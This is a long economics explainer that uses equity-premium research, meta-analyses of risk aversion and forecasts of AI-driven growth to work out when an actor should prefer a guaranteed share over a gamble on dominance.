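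The newest version of this explanation adds borrowing limits. Kozliakov, Marin and Singh (2026), in *Can Models with Idiosyncratic Risk Solve the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, used US household data from 1992 to 2017 to study families with high incomes but little wealth. These families can afford to hold bonds and stocks, but a bad year could leave them unable to borrow. Kozliakov and colleagues found that this risk could explain 94 percent of the market's Sharpe ratio (the average premium divided by its standard deviation) with a γ of 5, 42 percent with a γ of about 3.3 and 7 percent with a γ of 2.

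The estimate is imprecise. If the families' risk rises in recessions only as sharply as the weak end of the 95 percent confidence interval implies, a γ of 5 would explain only about 15 percent of the premium. High-income households with more wealth outnumber these families about two to one among owners of financial assets, and their consumption predicts a negative premium. Kozliakov and colleagues suggest that these households value wealth for its own sake, which would make their consumption a poor guide to how they value stocks. A γ of 5 may therefore describe people close to their borrowing limits better than it describes a great power or a rich company.

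Borrowing limits can raise the premium in another way. In a model by Constantinides, Donaldson and Mehra, young people would like to borrow to buy stocks but can't, because lenders won't accept future wages as security. That leaves middle-aged investors to set stock prices. Their consumption depends more on how stocks perform, so they demand a higher premium.

Many households own no stocks, and their steady consumption makes the average vary less. Mankiw and Zeldes found that stockholders' consumption varies more than other people's and follows the market more closely. Using only stockholders' consumption lowers the γ that the premium implies, though not enough to solve the puzzle.

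### Preferences that are not CRRA

CRRA uses one number, γ, for two attitudes. A high γ means that people dislike uncertainty about next year's consumption, but also that they dislike consuming less this year than next, even when they are sure of both amounts. These attitudes need not go together, and Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin gave each its own parameter, using γ for risk and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution for the willingness to shift consumption between years.

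With these preferences, a person can be very averse to risk without being eager to borrow against future growth, so a high γ no longer implies a high riskless rate. But if growth is unpredictable from year to year, the premium is still γσ², and γ still has to be nearly 50. Epstein and Zin believed they had also explained the premium. Mehra and Prescott disagree because Epstein and Zin used stock market wealth as a proxy for all wealth, including future wages, which overstates how closely people's wealth follows stock returns. Of the two parameters, only γ matters for a single gamble on dominance, so evidence about how people spread their spending over time may measure the wrong one.

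Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron combined Epstein and Zin's preferences with long-run risks. In their model, the growth rate of consumption drifts up and down slowly. A slight fall in the growth rate lowers expected consumption for many years, so stock prices fall at once. This makes stocks much riskier than year-to-year changes in consumption suggest, and a γ of about 10 is enough. The weakness is that the drift is too small to see clearly in a few decades of data. *Short-horizon Duesenberry Equilibrium* makes a similar criticism of all the leading explanations, which is that each adds a hidden variable or a parameter that can barely be estimated from the data.

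Option prices offer another check, because they imply both how much investors will pay to insure against market swings and a lower bound on the equity premium. Jung and Marin (2026), in *Looking for Risk*, find that models that solve the equity premium puzzle with high risk aversion tend to understate both amounts.

In models with habit formation, people get used to a standard of living and get utility only from consumption above that habit. If someone consumes 1 unit and has a habit of 0.8, a 10 percent cut in total consumption halves the amount above the habit. The effective γ is then five times the parameter in the utility function. In John Campbell and John Cochrane's version, the parameter is 2, but effective risk aversion is around 35 in normal times and rises in recessions. Mehra and Prescott regard such values as implausibly large, so they think habits help explain the low riskless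 rate more than the premium.

If habits are the explanation, no single γ can describe both a market fluctuation and a contest for dominance, because a habit strongly affects how an actor values small changes but hardly matters once it has hundreds of units. Suppose an actor has logarithmic utility above a fixed habit of 0.8 units and now holds 1 unit, so its effective γ is 5. In the thousandfold contest at even odds, this actor values the gamble at about 21 guaranteed units. An actor whose γ is 5 at every level of holdings values it at only 1.2.

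### A premium for something other than risk

Mehra later concluded, in *The Equity Premium Puzzle* (2006), that the premium is not a reward for bearing the economy-wide risk that investors can't diversify away. Taxes are one alternative explanation. Mehra and Prescott's 2003 review describes how the US tax rate on corporate payouts fell from 43 percent in 1955–1962 to 17 percent in 1987–2000, and how pension funds and retirement accounts became free to hold stocks untaxed.

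In the model behind this argument, by Ellen McGrattan and Prescott, a dollar of a company's buildings and machines is worth to its owner one dollar minus the payout tax. The fall in the tax rate raises that value from 57 to 83 cents. Spread over forty years, this adds almost one percentage point a year to stock returns, a windfall for investors who didn't foresee it. One difficulty with the tax account, noted in Mehra's 2003 paper, is that nobody knows the tax rate of the investors who set stock prices. Separately, Treasury bills may pay little because they are so easy to sell.

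If this view is right, dividing the premium by the variance of consumption doesn't measure risk aversion. Mehra and Prescott call it "a bad way" to estimate γ, like measuring gravity by dropping a feather and ignoring air resistance. They prefer evidence such as the small pay premiums for jobs with uncertain incomes. They also note that standard growth models reproduce business cycles only when utility is close to logarithmic, which means a γ of about 1.

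The size of the premium also depends on the choice of safe asset. Stocks pay out over decades, while a Treasury bill matures within months. *Purifying the Equity Premium* (Polk and Vuolteenaho, 2025) compared stocks with long-term inflation-linked government bonds, using borrowing to match the bonds' time horizon to that of stocks. From 1997 to mid-2025, US stocks beat bills by 8.4 percentage points a year. Long-term bonds accounted for 4.6 of those points, leaving 3.8 for the risk in companies' payouts.

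The remaining premium is also more volatile, so its Sharpe ratio is only 0.10, compared with 0.53 for the usual premium. Dividing the Sharpe ratio by the volatility of stockholders' consumption gives the lowest γ that could explain the premium, which is about 2, down from about 14 for the usual premium. In a stricter calculation that uses everyone's consumption and its actual correlation with returns, γ falls from 110 to 22.

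These results rest on less than thirty years of data. If the sample had ended in 2021, before long-term bonds crashed, stocks would have done worse than the matched bonds. Polk and Vuolteenaho also acknowledge that their method shifts the puzzle from stocks to bonds, since it doesn't explain why long-term bonds that look safe paid so much more than bills.

Investors may also have expected different returns from those they received. In *Historically, stocks have offered a big premium over bonds*, Tully (September 2026) reported that the expected extra return on US stocks over Treasuries had fallen below one percentage point. With the historical variance of consumption, a one-point premium implies a γ of 8 under the simple formula. People's dislike of risk is unlikely to have fallen by five-sixths. Mehra had earlier argued that expected premiums tend to be low after stock prices have risen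 sharply, and that a low premium doesn't show that the long-run average has changed.

### The values that survive

This evidence doesn't justify setting γ at 50, a figure that follows only if average consumption captures all the risk investors face and the whole premium compensates them for bearing it. The right value depends on which explanation is correct. The table applies the candidate values to the choice between an even split and the thousandfold contest in which the loser keeps 200 units. The last column is an illustration calculated from the CRRA formula.

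| Explanation of the premium | γ | Largest acceptable risk of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run risks, or Rietz's disasters | 10 | 1 in 2 million |
| Household risk with borrowing limits | 5 | 1 in 700 |
| Barro's disasters | 4 | 1 in 150 |
| Long-term bonds as the safe asset, with stockholders' consumption | 2 or more | 1 in 10 or less |
| Taxes and easily sold bills, with γ taken from business cycles | 1 | about 1 in 4 |

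If the loser keeps only 1 unit, the disagreement matters much less. An actor with a 90 percent chance of winning then prefers the even split whether its γ is 4 or 48, and would gamble only if its γ were slightly below 1 or lower. Stock returns do little to rule out such a low γ, because if taxes and the convenience of bills explain most of the premium, a γ of 0.5 fits the returns about as well as a γ of 2.

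## What do consumption data, surveys and experiments say about risk aversion?

Economists can't tell from stock returns alone whether γ is 0.5, 2 or 10, so they have also estimated it from household consumption, laboratory bets, game shows, working hours, reported happiness and tax rates. Most of these estimates are far below the 40 or more that the simplest equity premium calculation gives. Many are close to 1, the value above which a gamble's certainty equivalent stays below a fixed limit, however large the prize.

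### A thousand estimates from consumption

The meta-analysis *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) pools 1,021 estimates from 92 earlier studies. It is the largest collection of estimates that separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. All the studies infer γ from the relationship between consumption and asset returns, and they estimate the willingness to shift consumption between years separately, usually with Epstein and Zin's preferences.

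| | Economics journals | Finance journals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 590 | 431 |
| Raw mean | 7.50 | 45.05 |
| Raw median | 1.26 | 17.82 |
| Mean after correcting for publication bias | 1 | 2 to 7 |

The raw means are far above the medians because some estimates are enormous. The estimates differ between the two fields partly because finance studies tend to rely almost entirely on asset prices, while economics studies often model the whole economy. But studies are sorted by journal, so two that use the same method can end up in different columns.

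The raw averages are too high if researchers hold back low results. Few economists believe that people enjoy risk, so a negative estimate looks like a mistake, and a researcher may drop it or try another specification. An estimate of 30 raises less suspicion because γ has no obvious upper limit.

Suppose γ is really 1, errors follow a normal distribution and researchers discard every negative estimate. Studies with a standard error of 0.2 almost never produce a negative estimate, so their average stays at 1. The remaining estimates average about 2.8 when the standard error is 3 and about 8.4 when it is 10.

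If this kind of selection is at work, published estimates should rise with their standard errors. Elminejad and colleagues first plotted each estimate against its precision. Without bias, the plot should look like an upside-down funnel, with imprecise estimates scattered evenly on both sides of the precise ones. Instead, low estimates were missing, and the most precise estimates clustered around 1. They then related the estimates to their standard errors with a fitted line, whose slope measures the bias and whose intercept is the predicted estimate from a perfectly precise study. In four versions of this test, the intercept was between 0.7 and 1.1 for economics and between 1.1 and 3.2 for finance.

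Elminejad and colleagues also tried five other corrections, because the relationship may not be a straight line. These gave 0.4 to 1.2 for economics and 0.6 to 11.2 for finance, although the method that produced the 11.2 failed a test of its assumptions. The lowest figures in both fields came from a method based on p-values, which measure statistical significance. Unlike the other four, it allows for study designs that may produce both larger standard errors and different estimates. Elminejad and colleagues consider it conceptually better for this purpose, but their headline figures are higher than its results, so they may have removed too little bias.

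The 7 at the top of the finance range comes from a further calculation, which predicts what a well-designed, unbiased study would find. It gives 1.2 for economics (95 percent interval −10 to 13) and 7.2 for finance (−4 to 18). These intervals are too wide to show whether the true value is above or below 1. The same calculation gives 1.5 for stockholders, who appear to be much less averse to risk than other people.

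Economists often assume much higher values in their models. Elminejad and colleagues collected 446 assumed values from 200 published studies and found a median of 6. The most common value was 10, and many of the studies that use it simply cite Mehra and Prescott, who proposed 10 as an upper limit. An earlier version of the meta-analysis was titled *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022).

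Elminejad and colleagues argue that a mean of 1 should not be read as support for logarithmic utility. Under CRRA, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (the willingness to shift consumption between years) must equal 1/γ, so logarithmic utility requires both to be 1. An earlier meta-analysis by Havranek put the elasticity at about one third, which would imply a γ of 3. Logarithmic utility may therefore describe people's attitude to risk correctly but not their saving.

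### Bets in the laboratory

In experiments, researchers directly observe people choosing between gambles. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 subjects in 69 countries. The average curvature of utility for gains was 0.33, with a 95 percent interval of 0.31 to 0.36.

This number plays the same role in the utility function as γ, but it measures only part of people's caution. The experiments use prospect theory, which also allows for distorted probabilities. A subject may turn down a good bet because extra money is worth less to them or because a 90 percent chance feels like less than 90 percent. Expected utility explains all of the caution by the first cause, while under prospect theory the two are estimated together.

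One common formula for the weight that people give to a probability p is:

w(p) = b·p^a / (b·p^a + (1−p)^a)

Here a measures sensitivity to changes in probability and b measures optimism about gains. If both are 1, people treat probabilities as they are. Imai and colleagues found averages of 0.68 for a and 0.98 for b. With those values, people treat a 90 percent chance of winning as 81 percent, a 10 percent chance as 18 percent and an even chance as close to even.

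For an actor who has a 90 percent chance of winning 2,000 units and would keep 1 unit after losing, the threshold share is 86 percent with a curvature of 0.33 and undistorted probabilities. The average distortion lowers it to 74 percent. An expected-utility actor would need a γ of about 0.7 to be that cautious. For an underdog, the distortion instead makes a gamble on dominance more attractive.

The subjects may not resemble anyone who would choose between a guaranteed share and a gamble on dominance. University populations supplied 80 percent of the estimates, and only 57 percent came from experiments that paid real money. The results also depend on the format of the question, although a stable preference shouldn't. Subjects who work through a list of choices show less curvature than subjects who compare two gambles at a time. Imai and colleagues suggest that some apparent risk aversion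 comes from the difficulty of processing numbers. They cite an experiment by Ryan Oprea in which people still showed the usual distortion of probabilities after he removed the risk and left only the complexity.

### Game shows, insurance and lifetime income

Game shows offer larger prizes than most laboratories can afford. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) cites a study by Andrew Metrick, which found that game show contestants were close to risk neutral, and one by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, which found a γ above 10 in insurance purchases. According to Healthcare Economist's *What would you prefer* (2022), a broader review by the economist J. François Outreville found similar values in surveys and game shows, and much higher ones in financial choices and insurance purchases.

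Both ends of this range are hard to apply to a gamble on dominance. Game show contestants have volunteered to take risks, and losing a prize leaves them no poorer than before. Insurance customers are protecting themselves against losses that are often modest, and they may misjudge how likely those losses are.

Hypothetical questions can involve a person's entire income. In the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, Robert Barsky and co-authors (1997) asked people to imagine having a job with a guaranteed income for life. They could switch to a job that was equally likely to double that income or cut it by a third. People who accepted then considered a possible cut of half, and people who refused considered a possible cut of a fifth.

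The answers put each person's γ within a range. Under CRRA, someone who is indifferent when the possible cut is a half has a γ of 1, because doubling and halving are equally large steps on a logarithmic scale. Indifference at a cut of a third implies a γ of 2, and at a fifth about 3.8. Most respondents refused even the offer with a possible cut of a fifth, so their answers imply a γ above 3.8.

This test is the closest to the choice between a guaranteed share and a gamble on dominance, but respondents' answers had no consequences for them. The safe option was also their current job, so a preference for the status quo would look like risk aversion.

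Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, could also inflate the result. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates and found that people weigh losses about 1.96 times as heavily as equal gains. Someone with that degree of loss aversion who otherwise values every unit of income equally would be almost indifferent to an even chance of doubling or halving their income. A CRRA calculation would give this person a γ of about 1, although the true curvature is zero. In the standard contest for dominance, a defeated rival keeps its original unit, so loss aversion measured from today's holdings would not make it more cautious.

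### Working hours

Other methods use data that don't involve gambles to measure how quickly extra resources lose value. *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, 2006) uses people's responses to higher wages.

Suppose someone lives entirely on wages and their hourly pay rises by 1 percent. Each hour now buys 1 percent more. But if the person works the same hours, they also consume 1 percent more, so each unit of consumption is worth γ percent less. The value of an hour's pay therefore changes by (1 − γ) percent. If γ is above 1, an extra hour of work is worth less after the raise, and the person should work less.

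Income from other sources complicates this a little. When work and consumption don't affect each other's value, Chetty's formula can be written as:

γ = (1 + other income / earnings) × (income effect / substitution effect)

When wages rise, people work more because each hour pays more (the substitution effect) and less because they are richer (the income effect). Income from capital is about half of earnings in the United States, so if the two effects cancel out, leaving working hours unchanged, γ is 1.5. Working hours have fallen over the past century as wages have risen, which suggests a somewhat stronger income effect. Chetty estimates that the income effect is at most about a third larger than the substitution effect, which would make γ at most about 2.

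Chetty applied the method to 33 sets of estimates from tax changes, lottery winnings, long-run trends and other sources. The resulting values of γ averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.15 to 1.78. These figures would be too low if people value consumption more when they work more, since they might then keep working after a raise despite a high γ. Studies suggest that this effect is small, because consumption usually falls by less than 10 percent when people lose their jobs. Allowing for a somewhat larger effect than that raises the average γ to 0.97.

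None of the 33 sets of estimates shows working hours falling sharply enough to support a γ much above 2. This is strong evidence against very fast diminishing returns, because it comes from real decisions about a large part of people's lives. But it limits risk aversion only if people maximize expected utility. Asset markets, insurance and Barsky's questions give much higher values, and Chetty concludes from this contrast that diminishing marginal utility is only a secondary cause of the caution observed in those settings.

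The additional caution may come partly from spending that people can't easily change. If rent takes half of a household's income, a 10 percent fall in income means a 20 percent cut in everything else. After a much larger fall, the household would move somewhere cheaper and spread the loss across all its spending. Chetty (2004), in *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion*, estimates that such commitments make people about ten times as risk-averse toward moderate changes in income as toward large ones. This could reconcile a γ above 10 for insurance with one near 1 for working hours. The lower figure would then be the better guide to a contest over dominance, where the changes are enormous.

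### Happiness, taxes and saving

Layard and colleagues measured diminishing returns from how reported happiness varies with income. They used six surveys, collected between 1972 and 2005, with about 212,000 responses from more than 50 countries. They adjusted for age, education, employment and other characteristics, then found the γ whose utility curve best fitted the answers. The six results ranged from 1.19 to 1.34. The combined estimate was 1.26 (95 percent interval 1.16 to 1.37), and it barely differed between men and women or between younger and older respondents. At that value, an extra dollar is worth about 18 times as much to one person as to another with ten times the income.

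This consistency depends on people using the happiness scale evenly. If the step from 8 to 9 is a bigger improvement than the step from 4 to 5, the scale makes returns seem to diminish faster than they do. Layard and colleagues found some sign of this, but correcting for it lowered the estimate only to 1.24. More seriously, they compared people within the same country. Part of the happiness from a high income may come from being richer than others, which general growth doesn't provide. After adjusting incomes for personal characteristics, they also left out the highest and lowest 5 percent, because they believed many of these were measurement errors or temporary departures from a person's usual income.

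Tax schedules give somewhat higher values. Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, assume that governments set income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. Under CRRA, this implies:

γ = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

For example, if someone pays 20 percent of their income in tax, and 30 percent on the last pound, the formula gives a γ of 1.6. Groom and Maddison applied it to British incomes from 2000 to 2010, weighting each tax band by its number of taxpayers, and found a γ of about 1.5. Tax schedules back to 1948 gave similar results.

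These estimates are weak evidence on whether γ is above 1, because the formula gives a value above 1 for any progressive tax, where the marginal rate is higher than the average rate. If everyone pays the same percentage, the two rates are equal and γ is exactly 1. A government might choose a progressive tax for many reasons, including pressure from voters, and nobody can independently test the assumption of equal sacrifice.

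Groom and Maddison also estimated γ from saving. When the real interest rate rises by one percentage point, British consumption growth rises by about 0.63 points. The inverse of that figure gives a γ of 1.58, with a 95 percent interval of 1.18 to 1.99. After combining this estimate with others based on insurance, food purchases and happiness, they settled on 1.5 and rejected a value of 1. A larger meta-analysis of American and British studies, Acland and Greenberg's *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting* (2023), estimated 1.61, with an interval of 1.18 to 2.05.

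Nearly all the estimates in that meta-analysis come from saving behavior, so if people's attitudes to risk differ from their attitudes to time, neither result shows that γ for a gamble is above 1. Havranek's elasticity of one third implies a γ of 3, about twice Acland and Greenberg's figure, so even estimates from saving depend heavily on how researchers combine them.

Acland and Greenberg mention one line of evidence that suggests γ is below 1. If extra consumption quickly lost value, people would spend far more on their own safety as they got richer, because they would have little else worth buying. In a simple expected-utility model, γ can't exceed the percentage by which people's willingness to pay for safety rises when their income rises by 1 percent. Studies estimate that percentage at about 0.6. In Jones's model of extinction risk, it is about 1.2 at today's consumption with logarithmic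 utility, and 2.2 with a γ of 2. Acland and Greenberg set this evidence aside because they doubt that such a simple model captures how people think about death, an objection that applies equally to Jones's calculations.

### Which side of 1?

The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Typical stakes | Estimate of γ | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption and asset returns, economics journals | Yearly or quarterly changes in consumption | 1 | Very wide margin of error |
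| Consumption and asset returns, finance journals | Changes in consumption and asset prices | 2 to 7 | Corrections for bias disagree |
| Laboratory bets | Small sums, often hypothetical | 0.33 | Leaves out distorted probabilities |
| Game shows | Cash prizes | Near 0 | Unusual people with little to lose |
| Insurance purchases | Mostly modest losses | Above 10 | Commitments and misjudged risks |
| Questions about lifetime income | Doubling income or losing a fifth to a half | Mostly above 3.8 | Hypothetical, and favors staying put |
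| Working hours | Lasting changes in wages | 0.7 to 1, at most about 2 | Involves no gamble |
| Happiness surveys | Differences in household income | 1.26 | May partly measure status |
| Tax schedules | Nearly the whole range of incomes | 1.5 | Progressive taxes always give more than 1 |
| Saving | Changes in consumption over time | 1.6 | Measures patience as well as risk |

A reasonable range for risk aversion is 0.7 to 4, with the most support for values between 1 and 1.5. The lower end allows for people's distortion of probabilities, which the laboratory estimate leaves out. The upper end gives substantial but not full weight to survey answers about lifetime income. Values above 10 come mainly from behavior toward small losses and from asset prices, and both have other plausible explanations.

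Three of the ten estimates are below 1, one is at 1 and six are above it. This count overstates the evidence for a high γ, because the tax method can hardly give a value below 1 and the saving method may measure something other than γ. Without those two estimates, four are above 1 and three are below. The evidence favors a γ above 1, but not strongly enough to rule out a lower value.

That uncertainty matters most to an actor who expects to win. If the actor has a 90 percent chance of winning 2,000 units and would keep 1 unit after a defeat, the threshold share is 73 percent at a γ of 0.7, 47 percent at 1, 3.5 percent at 1.5 and 0.1 percent at 4. The actor would accept an even split if γ were above about 0.97, which is Chetty's average estimate from working hours.

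## How much growth does a given share need, and do forecasts reach it?

The threshold formula gives the smallest share that an actor should accept at a given win-to-lose ratio, m. An actor that already has an offer knows the share and instead wants to know how much growth would make it better than fighting.

With logarithmic utility, a share s is better than the gamble if it exceeds m^(−(1−p)). Raising both sides to the power −1/(1−p) reverses the inequality and leaves m by itself. Other values of γ need one more step, which is to subtract p and divide by 1 − p before taking the root:

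m > s^(−1/(1−p)), when γ = 1

m > [(s^(1−γ) − p) / (1−p)]^(1/(γ−1)), when γ is above 1

The second formula also works when γ is below 1, provided that p is less than s^(1−γ). Otherwise, no amount of growth makes the guaranteed share better than the gamble. For an even split and a γ of 0.5, this limit is the square root of one half, or about 71 percent. An actor with a better chance of winning than that should gamble rather than accept half of the total, however large the total becomes.

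In the standard contest between equal rivals, m is 2G, so the growth multiple has to exceed half the value the formulas give. The table shows the minimum growth at which an actor prefers an even split. These thresholds, like the others below, are illustrations calculated from the CRRA formula.

| γ | 50% chance of winning | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3.8 | never | never | never |
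| 0.7 | 2.4 | 51 | never | never |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 512 | 6 × 10^29 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 13 | 900 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8.7 |

The column for even odds is misleading because it assumes the winner gets 2G, when the winner gets 2G − 1. With that correction, the gamble at even odds is worth G on average, the same as the split, so any risk-averse actor prefers the split however small the growth. The correction is modest at other odds. With a γ of 1, it lowers the required G from 8 to 6.2 at 75 percent odds and from 512 to 507 at 90 percent.

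A smaller guaranteed share needs much more growth to be better than the gamble. The next table shows the growth needed for an even split and for a 10 percent share, both when the loser of the gamble keeps all of its present holdings and when it keeps a tenth of them. "None" means that the share is better even if the total doesn't grow.

| Share, and what the loser keeps | γ = 1, 50% odds | γ = 1, 90% odds | γ = 2, 50% odds | γ = 2, 90% odds | γ = 3, 50% odds | γ = 3, 90% odds |
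|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half, 1 unit | 2 | 512 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 10 percent, 1 unit | 50 | 5 billion | 9.5 | 45.5 | 7.1 | 15.7 |
| Half, 0.1 unit | none | 51 | none | none | none | none |
| 10 percent, 0.1 unit | 5 | 500 million | none | 4.6 | none | 1.6 |

If the total grows less than fivefold, 10 percent of it is less than the 1 unit that each rival has today. A loser who keeps that unit is better off than an actor who settles for 10 percent, so nobody should accept that share, whatever their γ. If the loser keeps only a tenth of a unit, every required multiple is a tenth as large. An actor with a γ of 2 and a 90 percent chance of winning then prefers an even split without any growth.

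### Which input matters most

For an actor with a γ of 2 or more, the required growth usually depends most on the loser's holdings. It rises in direct proportion to them and is less sensitive to the odds. Cutting the risk of losing from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the required growth for an even split about ninefold if γ is 2 and threefold if γ is 3.

When γ is near 1, the required growth is very sensitive to the odds. The same cut in risk raises the required multiple from 512 to a number with thirty digits, far beyond any physically possible growth. The requirement is also sensitive to small errors in γ. At 90 percent odds, it is about 32,000 if γ is 0.9, 512 if γ is 1 and 112 if γ is 1.1. No survey or experiment measures γ precisely enough to distinguish these values.

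At still lower values of γ, growth stops mattering, and the choice depends only on γ, the odds of winning and the size of the share. For an even split, this happens below a γ of about 0.58 at 75 percent odds, 0.85 at 90 percent and 0.985 at 99 percent. An actor that is almost certain to win therefore refuses half of everything unless its γ is almost 1 or higher.

An actor that has a growth forecast but is unsure of its odds can make the same comparison using the break-even probability p*. In this table the winner gets 2G − 1, the total minus what the loser keeps, because subtracting the loser's part matters at low multiples.

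| Growth multiple | γ = 0.33 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 57% | 63% | 69% | 75% |
| 4 | 57% | 61% | 71% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 59% | 64% | 78% | 89% | 95% |
| 100 | 62% | 69% | 87% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 70% | 91% | 99.1% | 99.95% |

With a γ of 2, the largest acceptable risk of losing is exactly 1/(2G), so doubling G halves it. Growth has a much weaker effect with logarithmic utility. An actor with a 50 percent chance of winning accepts the split at every growth multiple in the table, while one with a 95 percent chance always rejects it. A growth forecast changes the decision only if the chance of winning is between 63 and 91 percent.

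### From growth rates to multiples

Forecasters usually give annual growth rates. At a steady rate g, reaching a multiple G takes ln G / ln(1+g) years. A thousandfold expansion takes about 234 years at 3 percent a year, 72 years at 10 percent and 26 years at 30 percent.

People often misjudge this arithmetic. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first asking how much richer we will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, we would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30.

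Nearly all these forecasts are of gross domestic product (GDP), often only that of the United States, while G refers to everything the rivals could divide. The two may differ because a victor could also take land, or resources in space that no one uses yet, and GDP includes neither.

### Small multiples

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30.

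Many of the low forecasts come from adding up the gains from individual tasks. Daron Acemoglu estimates that firms will find it profitable to automate 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and will save 27 percent of labor costs on them, which raises productivity by at most 0.71 percent in total. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other numbers into the same formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's rate. This disagreement hardly matters for the choice between a share and a gamble, because even at the higher rate AI would make the economy only about 7 percent larger after a decade. It is a more serious problem that both calculations date from 2024 and rely on estimates of what much weaker AI could do.

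A better argument for slow growth holds even if AI is powerful. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a chain of tasks in which the slowest hold back the rest. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do extremely fast, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

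A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. Economists often assume it is 0.5, which means the economy needs some of every task. Suppose labor is the only input, AI makes a fraction f of all work free, and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1−f)². Making half of all work free multiplies output by 4, and making 90 percent free multiplies it by 100. A thousandfold gain requires making about 97 percent free.

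According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti's paper puts output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Their results depend heavily on how quickly machines improve. In the fastest scenario, which assumes that every kind of machine improves at the pace of computer chips, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even this scenario is too slow and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by then, because automation will come sooner.

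### Moderate multiples

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated how capable AI will become from what capable AI will do to the economy. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, it covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public. Each group's median forecast for US growth in the years to 2030 was about 2.5 percent.

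Respondents also made forecasts for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. In that scenario, their median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s is 3.5 percent, and the AI experts' is 5.3 percent. The economists expected so little growth mainly because they thought adoption would be slow and uneven. Electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to affect productivity much.

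The economists' forecasts imply that US output in 2050 would be about 1.9 times today's without any assumption about AI progress, and 2.3 times today's in the rapid scenario, where AI can do almost everything. For an actor with logarithmic utility in the standard contest, the higher output raises the break-even probability from 62 to 65 percent. So if the economists are right, even rapid AI progress would barely change the case for sharing.

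The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts' typical range for the late 2040s runs from 2.3 to 9.3 percent, and some expect growth well above 10 percent. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. So fast progress in AI since the survey doesn't settle how much growth to expect.

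Moll and Imas, for example, think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, yet they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent. They argue that double-digit growth requires automation to spread quickly through the whole economy and people to keep spending heavily on what machines make. It also requires firms to invest and find buyers, AI to speed up research dramatically, and cyberattacks not to destroy much of the gain. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033, but they make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

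Even a very high growth rate takes time to produce a large multiple. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled three scenarios for the AI company Anthropic in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and US output in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts that output at $44.4 trillion, compared with just over $30 trillion now, which is a growth multiple slightly below 1.5. At a multiple of 1.5, an actor with a γ of 2 would gamble if its chance of winning were above two in three.

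The model leaves out robots and some ways AI could speed up its own development, so it may understate growth. Anthropic reports that several reviewers thought the model underestimated AI's effect on technological progress, although others thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment.

### Explosive multiples

The case for much larger multiples assumes that machines can do every task, including building more machines. Then no human weak link would slow production, and output could grow as fast as the machines can copy themselves. In their review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate even if machines did no research. Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory doesn't rule this out.

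In a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18 percent a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses this result to construct a path on which growth rises steadily from about 2 percent in 2026 to 18 percent in 2045. On that path, output is nearly seven times today's level by 2045 and reaches a thousand times today's level in the mid-2070s. If growth were 18 percent from the start, output would be 27 times today's level by 2045, so the size of the economy by then depends heavily on how quickly growth rises.

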